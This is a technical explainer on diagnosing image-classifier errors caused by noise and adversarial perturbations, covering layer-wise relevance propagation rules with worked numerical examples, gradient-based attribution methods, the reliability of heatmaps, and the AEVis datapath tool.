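The clean input (1.0, 0.4) gives h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 0, because ReLU sets h₂'s weighted sum of −0.2 to zero. The margin is 1.6, so the label is right. Noise changes the input to (0.9, 0.9). Both hidden neurons now have an activation of 0.9, so the margin is 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9 and the label is wrong.

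To explain the error, start with a relevance of −0.9 on the margin. The contributions to it are 0.9 from h₁ and −1.8 from h₂, and these are also their relevances. The next step divides each of them between the pixels:

- The sum for h₁ is 1.8 from x₁ and −0.9 from x₂. Its relevance of 0.9 splits into 1.8 for x₁ and −0.9 for x₂.
- The sum for h₂ is −0.9 from x₁ and 1.8 from x₂. Its relevance of −1.8 splits into 1.8 for x₁ and −3.6 for x₂.

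Pixel x₁ gets 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, and x₂ gets −0.9 − 3.6 = −4.5.

| | Clean run | Noisy run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.6 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Relevance of h₁ | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Relevance of h₂ | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Sum over hidden neurons | 1.6 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Relevance of x₁ | 2.0 | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| Relevance of x₂ | −0.4 | −4.5 | −4.1 |
| Sum over pixels | 1.6 | −0.9 | −2.5 |

The hidden unit h₂, which was inactive in the clean run, accounts for 1.8 of the 2.5 points by which the margin fell. Its main input is x₂, which the noise more than doubled. The comparison therefore suggests that the increase in x₂ activated h₂, which counts against the true class. Restoring h₂ to its clean value of zero would test this hypothesis.

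The change at the pixels is easier to misread, because subtracting one pixel map from the other doesn't show how much each pixel's change contributed to the fall in the margin. The relevance of x₁ rose by 1.6, even though the noise made x₁ slightly darker, which can only lower the margin in this network. Its relevance rose because x₁ reduces h₂, and this reduction affects the margin only when h₂ is on, which it wasn't before the noise.

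### Why the explanation should start from the margin

Many LRP analyses start from the logit of the winning class. For a wrong prediction, this tends to highlight evidence that the two classes share. In the invented cockatoo example, noise gave "cockatoo" a logit of 6.0 and "American egret" 6.8. Suppose that three neurons in the layer before account for these scores:

| Neuron detects | Adds to "cockatoo" | Adds to "egret" | Adds to the margin |
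|---|---|---|---|
| White plumage | 5.2 | 5.0 | +0.2 |
| Yellow crest | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Long neck | 0.5 | 1.8 | −1.3 |
| Total | 6.0 | 6.8 | −0.8 |

An explanation of the egret logit would mostly highlight the white plumage, which slightly favours the cockatoo. The error comes from the long neck, which is obvious only from an explanation of the margin between the egret and cockatoo logits.

The same problem occurs in real networks. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) compares four LRP maps for each of several ImageNet pictures, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Three maps explain the three highest-scoring classes, and the fourth explains ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. All four maps are almost identical. The paper attributes this to the ReLUs and pooling layers, which determine where relevance can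 flow regardless of the class being explained.

One remedy is to make one map for the class and another for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "not zebra", subtract the second from the first, and set negative values to zero. For a failure analysis, it's better to keep the negative values, because they mark what counted against the true class.

To explain the margin directly, an analyst can add a neuron to the end of the network, with a weight of 1 on the true class and −1 on the rival. For both the noisy and clean runs, the rival should be the class predicted in the noisy run. Otherwise, the two maps will explain different margins.

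Some researchers start from the softmax probability instead. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) sets each class's starting relevance to the derivative of the target class's probability with respect to that class's logit. Competing classes with high probability therefore count for more than those with low probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-implemented a similar idea for other attribution methods and extended it to vision transformers, with good results.

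When propagation starts from the softmax, the starting relevances add up to zero, so the map doesn't add up to the margin. They also approach zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, which leaves almost nothing to distribute when the classifier is confidently wrong. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the margin itself among concepts extracted from one of the last layers, using signed values so that a concept can count for or against the class.

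### Other rules, and which layer each one suits

The basic rule divides by cⱼ, so it produces very large shares when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 1.80 and −1.79 to a neuron give shares of 180 and −179. Several other rules reduce this problem.

- **Epsilon rule:** add a small constant ε to the size of cⱼ before dividing. Shares can no longer grow without limit, but the constant absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.
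- **Alpha-beta rule:** treat positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones share α times the relevance, the negative ones share −β times it, and α − β = 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp maps.
- **Positive-weight rule:** ignore negative weights altogether. After a ReLU, this is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.
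- **Gamma rule:** multiply positive weights by 1 + γ and leave negative ones as they are. This gives results between those of the basic and positive-weight rules.

The choice of rule matters even with two neurons. The next table uses the basic rule from the margin to the hidden neurons, then a different rule from there to the pixels. All results are for the same noisy input.

| Rule for the lower layer | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
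|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.6 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 3.24 | −4.05 | −0.81 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.8 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| Positive weights only | 0.9 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

All four rules attribute the wrong prediction to x₂. The positive-weight result is the easiest to read because it has no large numbers that cancel, but it hides inhibition. On the clean input, this rule gives 1.6 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so the noise appears to have reduced the relevance of x₁ by 0.7. In fact, only 0.2 of that drop came from the darker x₁, and the other 0.5 came from x₂, which has a negative weight to h₁.

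Using only positive weights in the last layers would be worse. The margin has a positive weight only on h₁, the neuron that supports the true class, so h₁ would receive the full −0.9. The last layers therefore need a rule that keeps negative weights.

A common arrangement for a convolutional network is:

| Part of the network | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Margin and last linear layers | Basic or epsilon rule |
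| Convolutional layers | Alpha-beta, positive-weight or gamma rule |
| First layer | A special rule for pixels |
| Max pooling | All relevance goes to the largest input |
| Average pooling | Inputs share the relevance equally |
| Batch normalisation | Merge with the neighbouring layer before starting |

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the last layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

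Recommendations for the gamma rule differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) places it in the upper layers, whereas *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes it as the usual choice for images, with either gamma or epsilon in the upper layers. The 2026 paper also states that a mixture of rules describes a network's behaviour more faithfully than any single rule, and warns that some rules assign relevance to inputs that do not affect the output.

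The first layer needs its own rule because, if black is coded as 0, a black pixel contributes nothing under the basic rule and gets no relevance. With salt-and-pepper noise, the map would then be blank at every pixel the noise had turned black, even if those pixels caused the error. The box rule avoids this by measuring each pixel from the lower end of its allowed range if its weight is positive, and from the upper end if its weight is negative. A black pixel with a negative weight then receives relevance, because making it brighter would have lowered the neuron's sum.

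These rules all assume that a layer computes weighted sums. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) point out in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* that the original method doesn't cover layers that multiply activations together. Attention in a vision transformer does this, so it needs additional rules.

Binder and colleagues also tested which rule best identifies the important pixels. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. A smaller area under the score curve means a better relevance map. On CIFAR-10, the area was 37.1 for the epsilon rule and 56.1 for the alpha-beta rule with β = 1. On ImageNet and a set of place photographs, the positive-weight rule came last of the five settings tested.

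This is evidence that the cleanest-looking rule isn't the most accurate. However, each map used one rule throughout. Replacing pixels also added noise, so the score may have fallen partly because the network performs poorly on images with random specks, wherever they are.

### Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

The simplest alternative to LRP is the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. When both hidden neurons are active, the margin of the two-neuron network is 4x₁ − 5x₂, so the gradient is (4, −5). Multiplying each rate by its pixel's value, 0.9, gives 3.6 and −4.5, the same result as the basic LRP rule.

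Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that this holds for any network whose only non-linear steps are ReLU and max pooling, provided that biases count as inputs. The argument goes down one layer at a time:

1. Suppose that each neuron j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the rate at which the score responds to it. This is true at the output, where the rate is 1.
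2. For an active ReLU neuron, aⱼ = cⱼ. Its message to neuron i is therefore (cᵢⱼ/cⱼ) × cⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ.
3. Adding up the messages gives Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. The sum is the rate for neuron i, so the same relation holds one layer down.

For these networks, basic LRP therefore adds no information beyond the gradient and the image, but the other rules give different maps.

Integrated Gradients compares the picture with a baseline picture, often a black one. For each pixel, it averages the gradient along the straight line between the two pictures and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. The results add up to the difference between the two pictures' scores. In a paired analysis, the clean picture can be the baseline, and the method then divides the fall in the margin among the noise's changes to the pixels. In the two-neuron network, x₁ gets −0.36 and x₂ gets −2.14, which add up to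 −2.5. This corrects the misleading rise in the relevance of x₁. But the method uses gradients from pictures with intermediate amounts of noise, which were not inputs in either run.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with added Gaussian noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *SmoothGrad*. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range and found little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the two-neuron network, the gradient at the clean input is (2, −1), but SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives about (2.4, −1.7) because the noise switches on h₂ in 19 percent of the copies. For a picture that is already noisy, SmoothGrad therefore describes the network's average behaviour around the picture, which may differ from its behaviour in the failing run.

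Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of one convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. An analyst can apply it to any convolutional layer, but deep layers have coarse maps. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each map has only 14 by 14 values for the whole picture. Grad-CAM can therefore show that the network's evidence moved from the bird to the branch, but not which specks caused the change.

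### Heatmaps of VGG-16 under random and adversarial noise

Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, used Grad-CAM to find where in a network the effects of noise appear. They tested VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, on five random images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used the attack tool DLFuzz to search for adversarial perturbations and found them for 48 percent of the images. For each perturbation, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They scaled the disturbances to between 25 and 400 percent of their original strength.

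They then made a heatmap for every convolutional layer and computed the cosine similarity between the heatmaps of the clean and the altered picture. Adversarial perturbations changed the heatmaps more than Gaussian noise did. The heatmaps generally changed more in deeper layers than in early ones, and most in the first layers of blocks 4 and 5. In a shorter conference version with 93 adversarial pictures, Renkhoff and colleagues note that the Gaussian noise usually didn't change the label.

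The researchers also counted compromised layers, which are layers whose similarity is below the median similarity under Gaussian noise. Some adversarial images caused wrong predictions while compromising few or no layers. The researchers take this as evidence that an attack needs to disturb only a few layers.

A problem with this definition is that Gaussian noise itself compromises each layer in half of all cases, because the definition uses the median. At the standard attack strength, adversarial pictures compromised a layer about 40 percent of the time, less often than harmless noise did. The adversarial average could still be lower if a minority of pictures changed a lot. The rate also rose to about 80 percent at both the strongest and the weakest settings. A weaker disturbance shouldn't have a larger effect, and Renkhoff and colleagues don't explain why it did.

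The comparison also mixes the type of noise with whether the prediction was wrong, because the adversarial pictures got wrong labels and the Gaussian ones mostly kept the right label. If each heatmap explained the network's output class, some of the change came from explaining a different class rather than from damage in that layer. Keeping the class fixed, or explaining the margin, would remove this problem. Comparing Gaussian pictures that lost the right label with those that kept it would also help.

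A layer whose heatmap changes a lot isn't necessarily the source of the error, for the same reason that the layer with the largest drift isn't. The study covers one older network and one attack tool, and it did not test the suspected layers by changing anything inside the network. A follow-up, *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023), found that the first layer of block 5 is sensitive to both kinds of noise and that its deviation is an unreliable sign of an attack.

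### Whether the maps can be trusted on noisy images

An attribution map of a noisy image can mislead if it depends on details of the noise that don't affect the label. A steady map can also mislead, since it may be steady only because it hardly depends on the network's decision.

#### Noisy digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, with 200 hidden neurons and pixel values from 0 to 1. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of up to 0.8 and compared four kinds of map. On clean digits, the basic LRP rule gave crisp maps, partly because the black background has a value of 0 and can't receive relevance. These maps deteriorated as the noise increased. The gradient maps had a speckled background even without noise but changed little as it increased, which suggests that the network kept using the same pixels.

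According to Kindermans and colleagues, the basic rule implicitly assumes that a picture contains no noise, so it treats a pixel's whole value as signal. Suppose, for example, that stray light adds the same amount to two pixels, and only the first also contains a signal about the class. A good classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first to cancel the light. If the signal is 1 and the stray light is 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and their relevances are 4 and −3. The −3 looks like evidence against the class, but the second pixel contains no information about it.

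They proposed two new rules that were much less sensitive to the noise. One uses many pictures to estimate how each input varies with a neuron's output, and distributes relevance accordingly. Its relevance maps concentrated on the centre of the picture, where digits differ. The evaluation was preliminary because they judged the maps by eye, on a few digits and one small network.

A speckled map can be correct, because the noisy pixels did contribute to the score and basic LRP divides that score exactly. The specks are unwanted when the goal is to see what the network has learned about the digit "4", but they are needed to find the cause of a noise error.

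#### Maps that change before the label does

The two-neuron network shows how a map can change while the prediction stays right. If x₁ stays at 1.0 and x₂ rises from 0.4, h₂ switches on when x₂ passes 0.5, and the gradient jumps from (2, −1) to (4, −5). The margin is still 1.5 there and doesn't reach zero until x₂ is 0.8. Large networks have a huge number of such switching points. Smilkov and colleagues tracked one pixel's gradient while adding noise too faint to see. The gradient fluctuated strongly, although the network labelled every image along the way correctly.

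Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Gaussian noise of 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the pixel range lowered accuracy only slightly but changed the maps considerably. The table shows the average correlation between the maps of the clean and the noisy picture at a noise level of 2.5 percent, less than a third of the level of the lightest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The last column is for a network they trained to give steadier maps.

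| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for steadier maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back.

LRP looks far more reliable here than in the digit study, but the two studies used different rules. Kindermans and colleagues used the basic rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input. Dombrowski and colleagues used the positive-weight rule, with the box rule for the first layer. Whether LRP is robust to noise therefore depends on the rule, so a study that reports LRP maps should name the rule for each layer.

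#### Networks with random weights

A map that never changed would score a perfect 1.0 in that table. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and making the maps again. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, by Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, summarises the results: many popular methods did not depend on the weights of the higher layers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best. Some methods behaved like edge detectors and produced much the same outline of the object whatever the weights were.

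The positive-weight rule can fail in this way because all its shares are positive, so each layer mixes the relevance further. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 percent of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40 percent to the other neuron in that lower layer. The table shows the results when all the relevance starts on one neuron or the other.

| Layers passed | Start on the first neuron | Start on the second neuron |
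|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two maps are almost the same, although they explain opposite outputs. This blending would help explain why Gu and colleagues found near-identical maps, since they used the same rule in every layer but the first. It may also account for some of the high correlation that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, because a map that has lost most of the information from the upper layers won't show the damage noise does there.

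Explaining the margin removes the common part, but in this example the remaining difference is only 0.008 per neuron. An analyst who uses positive-weight rules should therefore randomise the last layers as a check, or read the relevances from a layer near the top, where they have blended little.

#### Settings and training runs

Most attribution methods have settings that the user must choose. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 ImageNet pictures. Some methods hide parts of the picture and record how the score changes. Their maps could change a great deal with the size of the hidden patch, the strength of a blur or just the random seed. SmoothGrad's maps of ordinary classifiers changed with the number of noisy copies. Accuracy scores averaged over all the pictures hid this instability, which matters when explaining a single failure. LRP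 also has settings, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes the main drawback of older LRP rules as the need to tune or mix them for each dataset.

Maps also differ between networks that are identical except for their training run. Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, starting from different random weights. All were between 87.4 and 89.1 percent accurate. For each picture, they divided the strength of the average gradient map by the variation between copies. The ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation was about 70 percent larger than the strength of the average map. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM maps also varied, to different degrees. Averaging maps across tens of networks gave stable results.

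Woerl and colleagues want to learn about the data, so the variation between networks is a nuisance to them. But an analyst investigating one deployed classifier needs that classifier's own map, because an average over 30 others could hide its particular weakness. If the developers retrain the classifier, the analyst can't assume that the new version fails for the same reason.

#### Names for neurons

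Relevance on a hidden neuron is more useful if the analyst knows what the neuron detects. Some tools determine this automatically by running the network on a large set of pictures. Network Dissection compares the regions where a neuron is active with regions that people or another model have labelled as, for example, "bus" or "bed". MILAN generates a short description of the pictures that activate the neuron most.

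Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added Gaussian noise to the probing pictures, which looked unchanged even at a standard deviation of 0.05. The table shows the share of neurons whose name or description changed in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
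| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The difference between the tools suggests that much of MILAN's instability comes from how it writes descriptions, not from the neurons. Changes were also measured differently for each tool. A Network Dissection label counts as changed if the word is different, while Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to compare MILAN's descriptions. In another of their experiments, "plants" and "green grass" counted as different concepts under that score. Names were generally more stable in earlier layers. With Network Dissection, noise of 0.02 changed no names in the third block.

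The neurons' names come from the probing pictures, so noise in a single failing picture doesn't affect them. It is safest to name the neurons once, on clean pictures, and use the same names for both runs. Even then, a neuron that detects buses in clean pictures may respond to something else in noisy ones, such as a pattern of specks.

### Making the maps more reliable

Researchers have proposed using different rules, smoothing, and training the network differently as remedies. The evidence suggests that choosing a rule involves a trade-off. Positive-weight rules give steady maps but lose information about the class, and they did worst in the pixel-replacement test. The basic rule follows the network exactly but is sensitive to noise. Using different rules in different layers is a compromise between the two.

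Smoothing makes maps easier to read, but Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye, since nobody knows what the correct map is. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with gradient maps of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Averaging over a larger number of noisy copies made the two networks' maps more similar, by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. Smoothing can therefore hide real differences in how classifiers behave.

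Training addresses the cause of unsteady gradients, which is curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues show that

change in the gradient map ≤ H × L

where L is the length of the change to the picture and H is the largest curvature of the score along the way. They reduced curvature by keeping the weights small, replacing ReLU with a smooth version that has no sharp corner, and penalising curvature during training. Combining all three raised the correlations in the last column of their table. Moderate settings cost little accuracy, but strong ones lowered it.

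Adversarial training also makes the maps less sensitive to noise. Bansal and colleagues added noise to pictures and measured the rank correlation between the clean and noisy gradient maps. It was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained classifiers as for ordinary ones. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary classifiers must have averaged below 0.03, which means their clean and noisy maps were practically unrelated. However, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much less accurate on ImageNet, at 56.3 percent compared with 75.6 percent for the ordinary one.

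Neither kind of training helps explain an error a classifier has already made, because each produces a new classifier with different weights, which may not make that error or may make it for another reason. Both are useful to a developer who expects to investigate failures later and wants a network that is easier to examine.

An analyst with hundreds of failures can also look for patterns across maps. Spectral Relevance Analysis groups pictures with similar attribution maps to reveal the different strategies a network uses. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it with LRP maps in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. They were looking for shortcuts, such as a watermark that happens to appear with one class, rather than noise errors. The grouping worked less well when the relevant features were complex or one group was very small. If it has the same weakness on noisy pictures,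 it could find a common type of noise failure but miss a rare one.

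## Comparing the critical neurons of correct and wrong predictions

An attribution map divides a score among every neuron involved in a prediction, which can mean millions of neurons in a large network. Cao and colleagues built AEVis to extract a much shorter list, containing only the neurons that a prediction needs. The tool does this for a correct and a wrong prediction and shows where the two diverge. They published it in 2018 and an extended version in 2020. The "noise" they analyse is adversarial, and they didn't test random noise.

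Treating the most active neurons as the critical ones can be misleading, though the attack specialists who helped design the tool had been doing so. Cao and colleagues found that when a ResNet-101 was given a picture of a Shetland sheepdog, its most active feature map was one that detected a ball.

### Extracting a datapath

A datapath is the smallest set of feature maps, with their connections, that preserves the network's prediction for an image. AEVis selects whole feature maps instead of single neurons because there are far fewer of them, and all neurons in a map detect the same feature. For a picture x, it looks for the set S of maps that minimises

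(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|

Here p(x) is the network's normal prediction, p(x; S) is its prediction when only the maps in S are active, and |S| is the number of maps in S. The first term penalises any change in the prediction. The second adds λ for each map in S, so a map stays only if removing it would increase the first term by more than λ. For example, if λ = 0.01 and removing a map lowers the predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.85, the first term grows by 0.05² = 0.0025 and the second shrinks by 0.01, so the map is removed. If the probability would fall to 0.70, the first term would grow by 0.04, so the map stays.

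Trying every set is impossible, since even 100 maps have about 10³⁰ subsets. Instead of either including or excluding each map, AEVis gives it a weight z between 0 and 1. It multiplies each map's activations by its weight, replaces |S| with the sum of the weights, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks.

The 2018 version used a faster approximation that handled each layer separately and estimated the effect of removing a map as its activation times the gradient. Basic layer-wise relevance propagation computes the same product in a ReLU network.

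The datapath of a misclassified picture preserves the wrong prediction. For example, if the classifier predicts "monkey" for a panda picture, the datapath is a set of maps that is enough for it to output "monkey".

### Datapaths that differ by chance

Suppose a network recognises deer with three feature maps. A and B both detect a deer's head, and C detects antlers. The prediction stays the same as long as C and either A or B remain. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} then both have a penalty of 2λ, and the objective favours neither. If the tool picked A for the clean picture and B for the altered one, the two datapaths would be √2 apart, although the network had processed both pictures in the same way.

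Cao and colleagues found such a case in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Two datapaths for one deer picture had nearly equal costs, but each contained a different map that detected a deer's head. To make the choice less arbitrary, they added a penalty for differing from the datapaths already extracted:

cost = (p(x) − p(x; z))² + λ Σz + γ Σ‖z − z′‖

The last sum runs over the earlier datapaths z′, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the clean picture's datapath is {A, C}, choosing {B, C} for the altered picture now adds a penalty of 1.41γ, so the tool chooses A again. Cao and colleagues would have preferred to extract all the datapaths jointly but had trouble preserving every picture's label that way, so they extract them one after another.

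The penalty can also hide a real difference. Suppose the attack has weakened A, so that relying on it changes the prediction by 0.3. The objective is then 0.09 + 2λ for {A, C} and 1.41γ + 2λ for {B, C}. If γ is above about 0.064, the tool still selects A, and the datapaths look identical even though the attack has damaged one of the head detectors.

A set of neurons can also preserve the prediction without having produced it, because removing the other neurons changes the input to later layers and can switch on a neuron that was off. In the two-neuron network used earlier to explain relevance propagation, h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) is off for the clean input (1.0, 0.4). If we remove x₁, the activation of h₂ becomes 0.8.

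In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) measured how often distillation guided routing (DGR) selects inactive neurons. AEVis builds on DGR, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. DGR selected the top 10 percent of neurons in a VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and about 8 percent of the selected neurons had been inactive in the original run. The selection also depended on the starting values of the weights. Khakzar and colleagues then tested an algorithm that they had designed to fail. It had the same goal of preserving the output with few neurons, but 69 percent of the neurons it selected had been inactive.

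They recommend selecting neurons by their contribution to the output, which is zero for any inactive neuron. They didn't test AEVis, but its objective is similar enough to what they tested that an analyst should check whether the maps it selects were active in the normal run.

### Three pictures side by side

For each error, AEVis compares the datapaths of three pictures: the clean original, the attacked copy, and a clean picture of the class the network wrongly predicted. It draws the datapaths as three curves across the layers, with the attacked picture's curve in the middle. The distances between the curves show how far apart the datapaths are. The attacked picture's curve starts close to the original's, separates from it at a diverging layer, and joins the curve of the wrong class at a merging layer.

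To find out why the curves diverge, the analyst works backwards:

1. Open a layer where the curves are far apart, and choose the feature map whose activation differs most between the clean and the attacked picture.
2. Mark the neurons in that map that cover the relevant part of the picture.
3. Let AEVis find the fewest maps in an earlier layer that preserve the activations of the marked neurons. This is the same optimisation as before, with those activations in place of the prediction.
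4. Inspect what the highest-weighted map detects, and repeat from there if necessary.

For a merging layer, the analyst starts with the map that contributes most to the wrong label. Marking an area of the map helps because a feature map may respond to several things in a picture. In one example, the most relevant earlier map ranked third when the tool was set to preserve the whole map, but first when it was set to preserve only the marked neurons.

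### The panda and the cannon

The main case study uses a ResNet-101. In the 2018 tests, the attack reduced this network's accuracy on 1,000 competition pictures from 96.3 to 0.9 percent. One of the specialists chose a picture of a panda's head that, after the attack, the network labelled "guenon", a kind of monkey. The table lists his findings from early to late layers.

| Stage | What the network missed | What it falsely detected |
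|---|---|---|
| Datapaths begin to diverge | Boundary between black and white | |
| Soon after | | An animal's eye |
| Divergence is large | The panda's ear | A monkey's face |
| Merging layer | Other panda features | A monkey |

He then worked backward from a layer where the divergence was large. The map with the greatest difference in that layer detected round black patches, such as a panda's ears, and responded to the ear in the clean picture but not in the attacked one. Working back from this map, he found an early map that detects boundaries between black and white, which had also failed to respond. He reached the same early map when he repeated the analysis from two later layers.

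This explains only why the network didn't output "panda". At the merging layer, a map that detects monkeys responded to the top right corner of the attacked picture, where he saw nothing like a monkey. One step back, a map for monkey faces responded to the same corner, which contains a dark strip with a lighter patch on each side, like a nose between two cheeks. The clean picture contains the same pattern, but the map didn't respond to it there. Further back, he found a map for animal eyes that responded to a small spot, apparently created by the attack. He concluded that the false eye, together with the strip, had led the network to detect a face.

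In another case, the attack changed the label of a cannon to "racket". The network no longer detected the shafts of the cannon's wheel, and then missed the wheel. Maps for a racket's net and throat responded more strongly than before to streaks on the ground and to the gun mount.

### What the evaluation score counts

Cao and colleagues also measured how often AEVis finds a diverging-merging pattern. At each layer, they calculated

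gap = distance from the attacked picture to the original − distance from the attacked picture to the wrong class

If these distances are 3 and 5 at one layer and 6 and 4 at a later one, the gap (the first distance minus the second) rises from −2 to 2. A comparison counts as showing the pattern only if the gap grows at each of the last eight layers and is largest at the last layer.

They attacked ten pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each picture that the network then misclassified, they took 20 clean pictures of the wrongly predicted class and ranked them by how similar their datapaths were to the attacked picture's. The top-1 score is the average number of patterns found with the most similar picture, and the top-5 score is the average number found with the five most similar.

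| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGR | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| AEVis | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.209 |
| AEVis, per comparison | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

AEVis clearly did better than DGR. Its top-5 score of 0.209 means that about one in 24 comparisons showed the pattern, the same rate as for the top-1 score, not that AEVis explained 21 percent of the errors. If the gap rose or fell at random, with even odds at each layer, eight rises in a row would occur in 0.4 percent of comparisons, so the result of 4 percent is probably not chance. Still, about 96 percent of the comparisons did not show the pattern, even though the network had misclassified all of these pictures. The criterion is strict, since one small dip in the last eight layers fails it, but the smooth divergence and merging in the panda case are still a poor guide to typical errors.

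### Whether AEVis found the root cause

Cao and colleagues call the missed black-and-white boundary the root cause of the failure to recognise the panda. They also acknowledge that datapaths have no ground truth, so they scored the tool on a pattern they expected to see. That score can show that one extraction method brings out the pattern better than another, but not that the maps it selects caused the error. Some movement towards the wrong class is expected near the end of the network anyway, because the attacked picture's datapath must preserve the wrong label.

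The case study depends on one specialist, who had helped to design the tool and had analysed the same two attacked pictures with the 2018 version. He then traced the panda error to the missed ear. In 2020, with a tool that made it easier to trace contributions backwards, he placed the root cause earlier in the chain, at the boundary. Tracing further back would eventually lead to the altered pixels. A step should count as the root cause if repairing it would restore the right label, but nobody tested this. The specialist did reach the same early map from three later layers, which gives his account some support. But all three traces used the same method on the same picture, and a boundary detector that feeds much of the network might appear in any of them.

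He also had no measure of how much the false monkey face and the loss of the ear each contributed to the wrong prediction. If the false face alone was enough to change the label, restoring the ear would not have helped.

Cao and colleagues report that another network, VGG-16, failed differently on the same attacked picture, labelling it "beagle" with a probability of 0.46. There was no obvious merging layer, and a map that detects a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's ear. The ear, which ResNet-101 missed, therefore seems to have misled VGG-16. An explanation found in one network can't be assumed to hold for another, even for the same picture.

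AEVis is better understood as a way to find hypotheses quickly, which the specialist also praised. Extracting the datapaths takes a few minutes, and each backward step takes about five seconds, or less than a second with the older, less accurate approximation. Networks with thousands of layers don't fit on the screen, and the display becomes hard to read with more than a few datapaths. Cao and colleagues designed the tool for convolutional networks and left turning its diagnoses into defences to future work.

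### Changing the picture and watching the neurons

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) introduced Perturber, a browser tool that lets the user look for new errors, whereas AEVis starts from one that has already happened. Perturber shows a three-dimensional scene with, for example, a dog or a fire engine, and has controls for more than 20 properties, including lighting, texture, background, viewing angle and the amount of fine detail. The user moves a slider and immediately sees how the predictions and the activations of selected neurons change. Because the scene is artificial, the user can vary one property while keeping the others fixed. The tool can also run two versions of the same network side by side, such as an ordinary Inception-V1 and one trained on adversarial perturbations.

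Five machine-learning researchers, including three of the paper's authors, tried it. Two noticed that the adversarially trained network was very sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then tested this on a different network, ResNet-50, using real photographs with misleading backgrounds. The ordinary version classified 22.3 percent correctly and the adversarially trained version 12.3 percent, barely above the 11.1 percent expected from guessing. In their region tests, Moayeri and colleagues also found that adversarially trained ResNets depended unusually heavily on the background.

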